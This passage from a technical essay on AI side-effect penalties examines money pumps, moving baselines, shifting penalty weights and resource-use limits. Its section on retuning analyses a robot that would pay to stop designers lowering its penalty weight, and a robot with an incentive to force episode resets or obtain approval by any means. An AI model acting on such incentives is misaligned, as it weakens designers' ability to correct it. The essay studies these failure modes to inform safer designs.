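The robot chooses A in the first building and B in the second. This is the same menu dependence as in the room with the vase, where a new default action made the robot prefer the straight route.

This effect is limited if the deviation measure obeys the triangle inequality, meaning that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The robot prefers A to B whenever A's lead in task utility exceeds A's weighted penalty minus B's, and the triangle inequality keeps that difference to at most λ times the deviation between A and B. Changing the default can therefore reverse a close choice, or a choice between very different results, but it cannot make the robot give up much task utility when the two results are nearly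 the same.

Designers may even want the reversal. Somebody installed the closer because they wanted the doors shut, and a robot that follows the default acts in line with that wish without being told about it. This reason doesn't apply if the default is an accident, or if somebody chose it to steer the robot.

A critic might try to build a cycle from the robot's choices in the two buildings. Gustafsson discusses a similar attempt, based on Broome's example of a man whose preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering form a cycle. Some of those preferences are what Gustafsson calls non-practical, because nobody could face a choice between the two options. Nobody can offer the man a choice between mountaineering and "home when the only alternative is Rome", because mountaineering would then be an alternative. Similarly, nobody can offer the robot a choice between "A where the doors would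 stay open" and "B where they would close", because the doors in any one building would either stay open or close.

Gustafsson is less lenient toward the agent, because he uses much the same rule as Broome for when two outcomes count as different. He argues that a person may reasonably care about cowardice, but not about the mere fact that mountaineering was an option. A trader can offer "home without being a coward" against mountaineering, so a cycle that includes that outcome can be exploited. For the cleaning robot, the difference that matters might be whether it has overridden somebody's arrangement of the building. If designers score that difference directly, it becomes part of the task utility, and the no-cycle proof covers it.

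### Paying a default that moves

The proof assumes that an agent that refuses an offer keeps what it has. Suppose a robot leases one of two equally good tools, X and Y. Every night the supplier's system swaps it for the other and deducts a fee of 1, unless the robot stops the swap. Stopping it incurs a penalty of 2, because it makes the world differ from what would otherwise have happened.

Doing nothing scores −1 and resisting scores −2, so the robot lets the exchange happen. The next night it pays another 1 to get X back. After ten nights it has X again and has paid 10 in fees. The supplier could raise the fee to anything below 2 and the robot would still pay. The penalty here applies to each attempt to stop the cycle, whereas in the no-cycle proof it applies to each step of the cycle.

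Whether this happens depends on the baseline and the deviation measure. Under the starting-state baseline, keeping X has no penalty, so the robot resists on the first night. This protection comes from the same incentive to keep the world unchanged that made the agent take the customer's sushi. Resisting also has no penalty under relative reachability with γ_r = 1 if the robot could still exchange the tools later, because keeping X then makes no state unreachable. The initial-inaction baseline gives no such protection when the deviation measure penalises holding the other tool. The tools alternate in the do-nothing world, so a robot that kept X would incur a penalty on every night when that world had Y.

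Foresight helps in some cases. Suppose the robot can cancel all ten exchanges on the first night for a single penalty of 2. A robot that plans ahead cancels, because it would otherwise pay 10 in fees. But suppose the designers use AUP without scaling, set λ to 1, and include an auxiliary reward of 1 for each unit of money the robot has at the end. Cancelling would leave the robot with 10 more than doing nothing would, and AUP counts this expected gain as impact. The total penalty for cancelling rises to 12, so the robot pays the fees instead. It cancels only if λ is below about 0.83 or the penalty counts only losses.

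Whether the supplier has exploited the robot depends on the objective used to judge the robot's choices. Gustafsson's central assumption, the Principle of Unexploitability, is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free. Judged by the task reward, the robot does this repeatedly. Judged by its own objective, it could not have kept X for free, because resisting for ten nights would have scored −20 and paying scored −10. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) defines a dominated strategy as one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The robot's strategy costs more money but has less impact, so it is not dominated.

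The designers have still lost 10. They added the penalty to prevent damage, and the robot would have damaged nothing by keeping its own tool. They care about impact only as a sign of possible harm, so for them the loss brought no benefit. One remedy is to define the default as the robot keeping its current possessions, rather than sending no command. This restores the condition required for the no-cycle proof, but designers then have to specify which processes the robot may stop without a penalty, and sparing them that judgement was much of the purpose of impact penalties.

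### Regret theory

Economists have long studied people whose satisfaction depends on something that did not happen. Loomes and Sugden (1982), in *Regret theory*, proposed that people value the result of a choice partly by comparing it with what another choice would have brought. Bell's *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, from the same year, explores the possibility that expected utility appears to fail because money alone does not fully describe an outcome. Someone who learns that a different decision would have paid better may feel a loss, and may be willing to give up some money to avoid that feeling.

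Regret can produce a true cycle. Suppose one of three equally likely states will occur, and the three available actions pay as follows.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

All three actions offer the same chances of the same amounts, so an expected-utility maximiser who cares only about money is indifferent between them. Now suppose someone gives large differences more than proportional weight, so that a difference of 1 counts as 1 and a difference of 2 counts as 4. Compared with B, action A pays 1 less in two states and 2 more in the third, which favours A by 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. The same calculation favours B over C, and C over A. A trader could charge this person a small fee for each swap from B to A, from A to C, and from C back to B.

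The cycle arises because each comparison has its own reference point. The person judges A by what B would have paid when comparing it with B, and by what C would have paid when comparing it with C. An impact penalty instead compares every option in a given choice with the same default. When the robot chooses among A, B and C, it therefore gives each option a single score, so its ranking of the three cannot form a cycle.

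In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend regret theory to choices among more than two actions. They show that, under this extension, someone with non-transitive pairwise preferences will not cycle endlessly, and nobody can bankrupt them with a money pump.

### Reference points that move with the owner

Stepwise impact penalties more closely resemble the theory of reference-dependent choice. In *Loss Aversion in Riskless Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1991) propose that people judge goods as gains or losses from a reference level, and that losses influence them more than gains. Changing the reference level can therefore reverse a preference, as changing the default does for the cleaning robot.

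Munro and Sugden (2001), in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, review evidence for such effects. In one experiment, the economist Jack Knetsch gave some subjects a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, and a few minutes later offered to exchange one for the other. Subjects in both groups tended to keep what they had. Munro and Sugden argue that if a few minutes of ownership can move the reference point, then each trade changes the preferences that govern the next one.

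They construct a cycle that Tversky and Kahneman's theory permits. A consumer can hold 1 unit of the first good and 3 of the second (bundle x), 2 of each (y), or 3 and 1 (z). The consumer always treats the current bundle as the reference point and values changes from it as follows.

| Change | Two fewer | One fewer | One more | Two more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First good | −14 | −13 | 12 | 13 |
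| Second good | −18 | −10 | 9 | 17 |

Moving from x to y adds a unit of the first good and removes a unit of the second, which is worth 12 − 10 = 2. Moving from y to z is also worth 2. Moving from z straight back to x removes two units of the first good and adds two of the second, which is worth 17 − 14 = 3. The consumer therefore makes all three trades and ends with the original bundle. This happens because losing two units at once hurts less than twice as much as losing one, so the value of the large trade back does not cancel the value of the two small trades.

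The robot with a fixed default avoids this because the penalty is the only part of its objective measured from a reference point. Task utility stays on a fixed scale, so the robot loses by going back whatever it gained by going forward. Sugden's *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (2003) similarly separates people's tastes into satisfaction with end states and attitudes to gains and losses of satisfaction. With weak additional assumptions, that version of the theory rules out cycles of choice.

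Munro and Sugden's theory rules out cycles with an axiom that if a series of willing exchanges takes a person from x to y, the person does not strictly prefer x once they hold y. Their theoretical reason is that the axiom extends a standard assumption about consumers to people whose reference points move. Their psychological reason is that whatever attaches people to the status quo should also hinder cycles, since every step of a cycle requires giving up what one has.

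They also prove that such preferences exist, using a family of utility functions in which a single long-run ranking underlies the person's preferences from every reference point. A person with one of these utility functions never willingly moves to a bundle that is lower in the long-run ranking than the current one, so a series of trades can never return to its start with a strict gain on the way. The no-cycle proof for impact penalties has the same structure, but uses the task utility in place of the long-run ranking.

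The parallel fails when the default moves, because attachment to the status quo then makes the robot go along with the cycle. Munro and Sugden raise the related problem that the status quo can be ambiguous. For someone who buys a newspaper every morning, the reference point on the way to the news-stand could be having the paper, as usual, or not having it, since they don't own it yet. Similarly, designers of a robot with a standing lease could set its default as keeping its current tool or as letting the usual exchange go ahead. The supplier can collect a fee only under the second default.

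### What money pumps prove

In Gustafsson's example of the standard money pump, a job candidate prefers a full professorship to an associate one, the associate post to a better-paid assistant one, and the assistant post to the full one. A dean charges the candidate $20 for each swap.

A candidate who knew all the offers in advance could avoid this. Suppose the full, associate and assistant posts are A, B and C, and only the last swap, from B back to A, has a fee. The candidate can reason backwards: "If I reach B, I will pay to return to A. I would rather have C than A with a fee." So the candidate swaps once, from A to C, and stops there. *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a pump that works even on an agent with foresight, because the exploiter is persistent.

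In Gustafsson's preferred version, the trader first demands a fee for leaving the agent with A. If the agent refuses, the trader offers B for A, and if it refuses again, C for A. The agent would accept C at the last stage, so the middle offer is effectively a choice between B and C, and it would take B. The opening demand is therefore a choice between paying to keep A and ending up with B. The agent prefers A even after the fee, so it pays, although refusing all three times would have left it with A for free.

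This pump works only on an agent with a cyclic ranking, and the ranking of a robot with an impact penalty and a fixed default is not cyclic. The pump also relies on what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The stepwise baseline fits this principle because the agent can still do nothing when it chooses. If outcomes are only states of the world, the initial inaction baseline does not fit it, because the agent gave up the do-nothing course with its first action. Gustafsson would probably see concern for that lost course as a mistake about sunk costs. Designers can reply that whether the robot or the cat broke the vase is still a fact about the damage, no matter how late the robot considers it.

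Thornley disputes how much money pumps establish, and argues that none of the theorems cited by writers on AI safety proves their common claim that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it maximises expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, connects the four axioms with expected utility but does not cover exploitation. Money-pump arguments do, but they need substantive assumptions that may be false. Some readers replied that "coherence theorem" had only ever been a loose label for results showing that an agent that avoids a certain kind of loss must have a certain kind of consistency.

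Thornley mainly argues against completeness. Suppose an agent has a preferential gap between A and B, and also between B and a slightly worse version of A. It may swap A for B and then B for the worse A, because neither swap goes against a preference. Thornley answers that the agent can adopt a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. Gustafsson doubts that an agent has any reason to follow such a policy if it does not prefer to do so when the time comes. Thornley, however, is asking what capable artificial agents will do, not what rationality requires of them.

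The inert robot doesn't need such a policy. It refuses B to begin with, and every swap it accepts raises its task utility, so no series of swaps can leave it with a worse version of what it had.

Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. Gustafsson's argument against cycles does not assume it, so someone who accepts all of Thornley's criticism can still hold that a cyclic ranking is open to exploitation, and a penalised agent still has to avoid cyclic rankings.

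*On money pumps* (Cubitt and Sugden, 2001) shows that behaviour can be invulnerable to money pumps even if it satisfies none of the standard consistency assumptions, so an agent does not have to obey the axioms to be safe. The forum post *Money pumping* claims that an agent is vulnerable only to the extent that it departs from the axioms. The leased tool challenges this claim, because in a fixed environment the robot ranks lotteries over whole histories exactly as expected utility requires, yet still pays a fee every night. The claim survives only if the robot's losses are measured by its own objective, including the penalty.

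Gustafsson holds that an agent's chance of meeting a money pump is irrelevant to whether it is rational, because rationality should not depend on luck. That chance still matters to designers in practice. A penalised robot in a room where nothing moves by itself will not make a cycle of choices that leaves it worse off, but one that manages subscriptions, automatic renewals or scheduled transfers constantly faces changing defaults, many of them set by other people.

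## What goes wrong when the baseline or the weight changes between episodes?

The proof that an impact penalty cannot lead to paid cycles assumes a fixed objective, but the objective often changes between episodes. The baseline may move to wherever the last episode ended, designers may retune the penalty weight λ, and an agent that is still learning may revise its estimate of the penalty. The agent can then satisfy the expected-utility axioms within every episode but make conflicting choices across episodes. Except for results credited to a named source, the numerical examples are calculated from the penalty formulas.

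### A hole in the wall

Suppose a robot can earn a one-time reward of 5 by drilling a hole in a wall. With a starting-state baseline, a λ of 1 and no discounting, it receives a penalty of 1 for every step in which the wall differs from its starting condition. If ten steps are left in the episode, drilling is worth 5 − 10 = −5, so the robot doesn't drill. If the episode ends after one step, drilling is worth 5 − 1 = 4, so it drills. The next episode starts with the hole in the wall, so the hole is part of the baseline and the robot is no longer penalized for it. The initial inaction baseline gives the same result, because nothing else changes the wall.

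Suppose a client offers the robot a different hole on each of ten steps, on the same terms. The penalty for a hole equals the number of steps left in the episode, so the robot accepts only when fewer than five remain. The last column recalculates the score as if the baseline had always been the original wall.

| Division of the ten steps | Holes drilled | Robot's own score | Score against the original wall |
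|---|---|---|---|
| One episode of 10 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Two episodes of 5 | 8 | 20 | 0 |
| Five episodes of 2 | 10 | 35 | −5 |
| Ten episodes of 1 | 10 | 40 | −5 |

The wall, the pay and the ten steps are the same in every row, so whoever sets the episode boundaries decides how many holes the robot drills. A client can get more holes by asking for shorter episodes.

A robot that can trigger a reset has a reason to do so. With ten steps left, it can drill, restart the episode and keep 4, but it would get 0 if it refused the job. If it has already drilled and has nine steps of penalty ahead, it would give up as much as 9 to restart. The main deterrent is any task reward it would lose by ending the episode early. Vika's proposal to restart the do-nothing history at each reward raises a similar problem, because a small reward could cut short the penalties for earlier damage.

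Episode boundaries don't affect the stepwise baseline. It penalises the robot once for drilling, so the job is worth 4 however long the episode lasts. But this is because the baseline moves on every step, which is also why it handles the open door and the accelerating car so badly.

### Resets in language model training

Developers of language models sometimes reset a baseline on purpose. During reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model and a reference model, a measure of how far the two models' probabilities for the same text differ. Like an impact penalty, this reduces the reward by a weighted distance from a baseline, but the distance is in the model's own behaviour rather than its effects on the world.

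According to *Scaling Up RL* (2025), this term may dominate training, so that the model stops changing much. To prevent this, the paper periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also refreshes the reference at fixed intervals, so that the model can keep changing without making one large jump.

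A reset of this kind has the same effect on the optimal policy as a lower penalty weight, as Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show. If π₀ is the initial model and each round of training reaches its optimum before the reset, then

$$\pi_k(a)\propto \pi_{k-1}(a)\,e^{R(a)/\lambda}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi_k(a)\propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{kR(a)/\lambda}$$

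Here R(a) is the reward for answer a, and k is the number of rounds. The result is the same as for a single round with weight λ/k. For example, suppose a model starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, the reward for one is 1 higher than for the other, and λ is 1. The model gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time after one round and 99.3% after five. Similarly, if the hole in the wall is drilled on the first step, ten one-step episodes with λ = 1 give the same score as one ten-step episode with λ = 0.1.

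Resets did more than weaken the penalty in experiments by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and their co-authors, who trained models to summarise Reddit posts using one reward model and judged them with a separate "gold" model. A small model trained with a fixed reference beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time, and one trained with resets beat them 78.1% of the time. Lowering the weight on a schedule while keeping the reference fixed helped, but less than resets did. The researchers think resets work better because they steer training towards regions where the reward model is more accurate. One larger model gained nothing from resets.

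These results support resets where designers want the model to end up far from where it began. A side-effect penalty has the opposite purpose. If its baseline follows the agent, the agent can change the room by any amount over enough episodes.

### A vase protected for 1.9 and broken for 0.6

Changing the weight can cause a loss even if the baseline stays the same. Suppose a job will break a vase, which counts as an impact of 1, unless the robot spends 1.9 on padding. At λ = 2 the penalty for breaking the vase is 2, so the robot buys the padding. The designers later decide the robot is too cautious and lower λ to 0.5. Somebody then offers it 0.6 to break the vase, and it accepts, because the penalty is now only 0.5 and it gains 0.1. The vase ends up broken, and the robot has 1.3 less than if it had never bought the padding.

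The robot has now spent 1.9 and received 0.6, so it is 1.3 worse off, and the vase is broken. It could have let the vase break during the first job and spent nothing. Each decision was correct at the weight in force, but together they are worse than that alternative at either weight, because the vase ends up broken in both cases and the penalty is the same.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) defines a policy as "sacrificing reward with certainty" if another policy is sure to do better under every reward function the agent might end up with. An agent never does this if it maximises the value of an "unriggable" learning process, whose expected result the agent cannot influence. A schedule of weights that the designers fix in advance is unriggable. But the theorem would apply to the robot only if it judged the first job by the weight it will have at the end. It would then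 let the vase break immediately, and the designers would gain nothing by starting with a high weight.

A robot that cares about later episodes but judges them by its present weight has a different reason to resist retuning. At λ = 2, it can foresee that it will break the vase to gain 0.6 once λ falls, which is worth 0.6 − 2 = −1.4 by its present standard. It would therefore give up as much as 1.4 to stop the designers from retuning it, or to lock the vase away. This is ordinary precommitment in Strotz's sense, because the robot would otherwise break the vase later.

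*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes ways to avoid such resistance. One aim is a seamless change of reward function, in which the agent behaves as if it did not expect the change. A robot designed this way has no reason to obstruct the retuning, but it also has no reason to plan for it, so it still buys the padding and later breaks the vase. The method preserves the designers' control, but the loss is still 1.3.

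Small adjustments to the weight can also have large effects. In *IncentRL*, Wu, Kang and Yin (2026) give the example of an agent choosing between an action with no reward or penalty and one with a reward of 1 and a penalty of log 4, or about 1.39, before weighting. The best action switches at a weight of 1/log 4, about 0.72, so the agent earns nothing at a weight of 0.75 and takes the full reward, with all of its impact, at 0.5. This makes the usual way of tuning λ risky. As Lindner and colleagues describe it, designers start with a high weight and lower it until the agent completes its task, but with a fixed step size they may go directly from a weight at which the agent does nothing to one at which it is unsafe.

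### Weights that adjust themselves

Researchers in constrained reinforcement learning often let an algorithm adjust the weight. They set a limit d on the expected cost J_C and maximise the expected reward J within it. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\big[J(\pi)-\lambda\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big]$$

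The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating λ, which rises when the agent exceeds the limit and tends to fall otherwise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls λ a learned price for violating the constraint and warns that it can oscillate. The agent breaks the limit if λ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if λ reacts too strongly.

If the weight oscillates, someone can exploit the robot repeatedly. Suppose the designers compare every episode with the same whole vase, allow an average of half a broken vase per episode, and add 3 × (cost − 0.5) to λ after each episode. At λ = 0.5, the robot accepts 0.6 to break the vase. The cost is 1, so λ rises to 2. In the next episode the robot pays 1.9 for a repair, because leaving the vase broken would incur a penalty of 2. The cost is now 0, so λ falls back to 0.5, and the robot will accept 0.6 to break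 the vase again. It loses 1.3 every two episodes. With a multiplier of 0.1 instead of 3, λ moves by only 0.05 per episode, and the same loss takes about 52 episodes.

Weights do change this much in trained systems. In the robot experiments of *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), the weight on imitating people's corrections rose above 1 early in training and settled at around 0.3. If the same weight had applied to breaking a vase, with an impact of 1, the robot would at first have given up a reward of 1 to protect the vase, and would later have broken it for any reward above about 0.3.

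*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the weight from episode to episode in five simulated environments. On average, it peaked at 25% to 46% of its permitted maximum and then declined slowly. The peak came within the first three episodes in the navigation and velocity tasks, and around the tenth in the DarkRoom environment. The vase example has the same pattern of an early peak and slow decline, with the agent first paying to protect the vase and later accepting less to break it.

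Engineers have tried to damp the oscillation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) treats training as a feedback system and uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which a neural network sets a separate weight for each state and the oscillation is worse. It proves that the weights converge under standard assumptions, and that any policy the training settles on is then optimal within the constraints. The proof covers only where training ends, so the agent can still lose on trades it makes earlier if any damage it does or resources it uses carry over between episodes. In most simulations nothing carries over, because each episode starts afresh.

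### Penalties that the agent is still learning

The original AUP agent has a third source of change, because it is still estimating its auxiliary values while it acts. After each move from s to s′, Turner and colleagues' algorithm applies one update to the table for every auxiliary reward, and to the table for the AUP reward itself:

$$Q_i(s,a)\leftarrow Q_i(s,a)+\alpha\big[R_i(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_i(s',a')-Q_i(s,a)\big]$$

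The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves. For the AUP table, the reward in this formula contains a penalty calculated from the current auxiliary estimates.

Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for each step on which the vase is whole, with γ = 0.9, α = 1, all estimates starting at zero and no scaling term. The true value of leaving the vase whole is 10, but the estimate is 1 after the first update, 1.9 after the second and 2.71 after the third. In the room with the vase, the shortcut is worth 1.71 more than the detour. At λ = 0.4, the penalty for breaking the vase is 1.64 after five updates and 1.87 after six. The robot therefore prefers the shortcut until the sixth update and the detour from then on, although neither the room nor the formula has changed. A scaling term would keep the scaled penalty constant here, since it would grow at the same rate as the penalty. But if the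 robot learned several auxiliary rewards at different speeds, the ratio of the penalty to the scaling term would drift too.

Turner and colleagues prove in three steps that the drift ends. If there are n auxiliary rewards and every estimate is within ε/(2n) of its final value, the penalty's total error is below ε, because it compares two estimates for each reward. The penalty therefore converges as the estimates do. The scaling term also converges and stays positive, so the penalty divided by the scaling term converges, and so does the AUP reward. Once that reward is within ε(1 − γ)/2 of its final value, the error it causes in the action values is at most ε/2, and further learning brings the remaining error below ε/2 as well. The factor of 1 − γ makes this a strict requirement. At the γ of 0.996 they used, an error of 0.01 in every step's reward can shift an action value by up to 2.5.

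The theorem requires λ to stay fixed throughout. It also requires finite sets of states, actions and auxiliary rewards, a discount factor below 1, and a scaling term that converges to a positive value. The agent must keep trying every action in every state while gradually becoming greedy, which means choosing the action it estimates to be best. The learning rates must sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, so the rates must shrink over time.

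Turner and colleagues' experiments do not meet all of these conditions. The learning rate was a constant 1, and the agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then a fifth of the time for the remaining 2,000. This probably did little harm in small gridworlds with predictable moves, where a shrinking learning rate would have no noise to average out. But the theorem applies only in the limit of endless training, so it does not guarantee what an agent prefers after 6,000 episodes.

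*IncentRL* describes a worse kind of drift. Its penalty is a weight times the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes associated with an action and the distribution the designer prefers. Wu and colleagues point out that the reward can change over time if the agent learns either distribution during training. This is harmless enough when the predictor improves by fitting observed outcomes, but a predictor that shifts only to resemble the preferences can lower the measured penalty while the actual outcomes stay the same.

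Suppose the preferred chances of two outcomes are 99.9% and 0.1%, and the true chances after an action are 30% and 70%. The divergence is 4.22. If the predictor drifts until it predicts chances of 90% and 10% for that action, the divergence falls to 0.37, and the agent will take the action for less than a tenth of the reward it needed before. AUP's estimates at least have a correct value to converge to. Wu and colleagues assume fixed distributions and a fixed weight in their guarantees, and they state that their theory does not establish convergence when either changes.

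### What the remedies cost

A fixed weight prevents the reversals over the vase, but designers have to choose it before they know how the agent will behave, and the right value varies widely between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports that the largest weight at which agents keep more than 75% of their unpenalised return is 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in two other environments and 30 in the remaining two. Some evidence suggests that designers lose little by keeping a good weight fixed. In *Posterior Inference in Latent Space for Scalable Constrained Black-box Optimization* (2025), a fixed weight did as well as an adaptive one or better on two test problems, probably because early estimates of the violations were noisy. Those problems involved searching for a good design under constraints, not controlling an agent over time.

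Designers can still tune the weight if they train a new agent for each value, so that no agent acts under two weights. Wu and colleagues do this, and the average weight they tried fell from 0.106 in the first round to 0.017 in the fourth. The method requires a full training run for every candidate weight, and it works only in simulation or another environment that designers can restore between runs.

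Freezing the auxiliary values is a similar remedy for learned penalties. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied AUP to SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life that has billions of states. Their agent first spent 1.1 million steps learning one auxiliary reward and its action values. They then froze these values and trained the agent on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps. In the one task with random changes, the agent earned 111% of the reward and caused 39% of the side effects of an agent with no penalty. The extra phase raised the computing time from 6 to 8 GPU-hours per trial, and frozen values cannot adapt if the environment later changes.

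However, they steadily raised the weight λ from 0.001 to 0.1 so that the agent would learn its task first, because an agent that faces a large penalty too early chooses to do nothing. They also warn that AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. A designer could use the schedule in a simulator, where broken things are restored in the next episode, and hold λ at its final value once the agent works where they aren't restored.

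If the baseline carries over between episodes, the robot is still penalized the next day for earlier damage, such as the hole in the wall, and the client gains nothing by asking for shorter episodes. But the baseline also goes out of date. If it is a starting state from last year, the robot treats a year of other people's changes as impact. If it is a forecast of what would have happened had the robot done nothing, the forecast has to cover a longer period every day. The robot also keeps incurring a penalty for changes that its owners have approved. People could update the baseline when they approve a change rather than on a schedule, but the robot then has a reason to obtain approval by any available means.

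Using one long episode removes the boundaries, so the robot can plan for everything that follows. But it also makes the penalties for lasting changes very large. Without discounting, a hole that stays for 1,000 steps has a penalty of 1,000, so designers would have to lower λ as the episode grows. Discounting limits the total. At γ = 0.9, even a permanent hole has a penalty of no more than 10, though the robot would still refuse to drill it for a reward of 5.

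A single episode with a fixed objective would also remove part of the reason for having the penalty. Turner and colleagues describe reward design as an iterated game in which designers provide a reward function, see what the agent does, correct the function and try again. AUP is meant to keep the world in a condition where the correction still helps. Designers who expect to make corrections have to accept that the agent's preferences will differ between rounds. They can limit the damage by retuning only when nothing the agent made sacrifices to protect can still be lost.

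## Do penalties on resource use raise the same problems?

A meter can record how much fuel, money or computing time an agent uses, so a penalty on that use does not have to compare the world with what would otherwise have happened. A fixed penalty per unit therefore passes all five tests. The problems return if designers limit average use, score use against a changing baseline, or discount the resource penalty differently from the task reward. Numerical examples without a named source are calculated from the definitions.

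### A fixed price per unit

A language model writes its answers in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and every token takes computing time. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses the penalty

$$\alpha\,\frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

where L is the number of tokens in the answer, L_max is the greatest length allowed, and α sets the strength of the penalty. If α is 0.4 and L_max is 4,000, each token costs 0.0001. Designers can charge that price as the model writes each token, so the penalty is an ordinary step reward.

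An agent that maximises its expected task reward minus such a per-unit penalty satisfies the four axioms. Unlike AUP, this penalty gives a history the same score in every environment, since using 800 tokens subtracts 0.08 whatever the default was and whatever else the agent could have done. If a lever burns either 0 or 20 litres of fuel with equal chance, the expected penalty is the same as for burning 10 litres, so the agent gains nothing by letting gains and losses cancel. The penalty does not depend on which actions are available, so the agent has no reason to give up reward to block its own moves. Its preferences stay the same between episodes if the designers don't change the penalty rate.

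A fixed penalty per unit of fuel can pass even the strictest version of the test, in which an outcome is only the final state of the world. If nobody refills the tank and there is no discounting, the total penalty is the penalty per unit times the difference between the first and last fuel levels, regardless of the route.

An agent with coherent preferences can still behave badly if its designers choose the wrong thing to meter. If the meter covers a whole building, the agent has a reason to switch off other people's heaters, much as the agent in the sushi restaurant had a reason to take the customer's food. Metering only the agent's own use avoids this. So does subtracting what the building would have used anyway, but that brings back the do-nothing baseline and its problems.

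The penalty per token can also vary with the length of the answer. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), one design is more lenient on longer answers, so that a model can reason as long as a difficult question requires. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 times the square root of the number of tokens. Each further token then adds about 0.0005 after the first hundred and 0.0001 after the first 2,500, so the state has to include the running total. The agent is coherent within each answer, but the total penalty depends on where one answer ends and the next begins. Two answers of 2,500 tokens have a combined penalty of 1.00, while one answer of 5,000 tokens has a penalty of 0.71.

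### A hard cap

Suppose a robot may use no more than 2 litres of fuel a day. If the state records how much fuel is left, the designers can remove any action that would exceed the cap. In the room with the vase, recording what is left of a five-move budget turns 11 states into 66, and the result is an ordinary MDP. The cap limits what the robot can do without changing how it ranks the remaining options, so the robot keeps to its plans.

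A cap is harder to apply when fuel use is partly random. If the robot must never risk exceeding the cap, it has to refuse a job with a one in a billion chance of an overrun, however large the reward. Treating an overrun as worse than any possible loss of reward violates continuity, because no gamble that includes an overrun is then acceptable. A large but finite penalty avoids this, but the designers have to tolerate rare overruns. With a penalty of 1,000, the robot accepts a job with a reward of 10 if the chance of an overrun is below 1%.

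### A limit on average use

Now suppose the robot may use 1 litre of fuel on average. It can stay at home, which uses no fuel and earns nothing, or make a delivery, which uses 2 litres and earns 10. Its best plan is to toss a fair coin to choose between them, which uses 1 litre and earns 5 on average.

If the coin lands on delivery and the robot replans under the same limit, it refuses to go, because the delivery will now use 2 litres for certain. Its best new plan is to toss again. If it tosses again whenever the coin lands on delivery and stops once the coin lands on staying at home, it is certain to end up at home with nothing.

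This plan violates independence, as the limit of half a broken vase did. The delivery by itself exceeds the limit, so the robot ranks it below staying at home. Under independence, it should then not prefer a coin toss between the two to staying at home, but it does.

Researchers call such a problem a constrained MDP, which has one reward to maximise and one or more others that must reach a set level on average. Csaba Szepesvári reviews the main results in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), and takes several of them from Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. The best policy may have to randomise, though with a single constraint it needs to do so in at most one state. The best action in a state can also depend on the agent's probability of starting in a different state.

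In Szepesvári's example, an agent starts on the left or on the right, and only rewards from the current step count. Being on the right earns 1 in both the task reward and a second reward. Moving from left to right earns 1 in the task reward but −1 in the second, and staying on the left earns 0 in both. The average of the second reward must be at least 0.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best chance of moving right from there |
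|---|---|
| 50% or less | 100% |
| 60% | 67% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 100% | 0% |

An agent on the left has the same options and rewards in every row. Its best choice still depends on the possibility of starting on the right, even though that did not happen, because it would have earned some of the second reward there, and a move uses up that reward.

### Why a fixed price cannot replace the limit

Replacing the limit with a penalty per litre does not reliably produce the same behaviour as the limit. With a penalty of λ per litre, the delivery is worth 10 − 2λ and staying at home is worth 0. The robot therefore always goes if λ is below 5 and never goes if λ is above 5. At exactly 5 it is indifferent between going, staying and tossing a coin of any bias, so it may toss the fair coin but has no reason to prefer it. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty would solve the original problem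 the "scalarization fallacy".

Adjusting the penalty weight during training may not help either, because the weight can swing around 5. In a simulation of a problem with one state and two actions, Szepesvári finds that the policy keeps swinging between extremes if the weight adjusts more slowly than the policy. If the weight adjusts faster than the policy, the policy settles on the right mixture, but slowly and with some oscillation. According to the post, nearly all the papers that learn at two speeds adjust the weight more slowly than the policy.

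Szepesvári concludes that constrained MDPs are a problem for the reward hypothesis, Richard Sutton's claim that every goal can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The hypothesis appears too limiting when the original problem has constraints. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) places constrained MDPs in a wider class of goals that, in general, no reward fixed over time can express.

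A partial reply is that the coin plan fits coherent preferences if the robot penalizes resource use at a rate of exactly 5. The robot is then still indifferent after the coin picks the delivery, so it has no reason to overrule the result. This reply works only if the robot keeps applying that rate instead of returning to the original limit.

### Can the limit change along the way?

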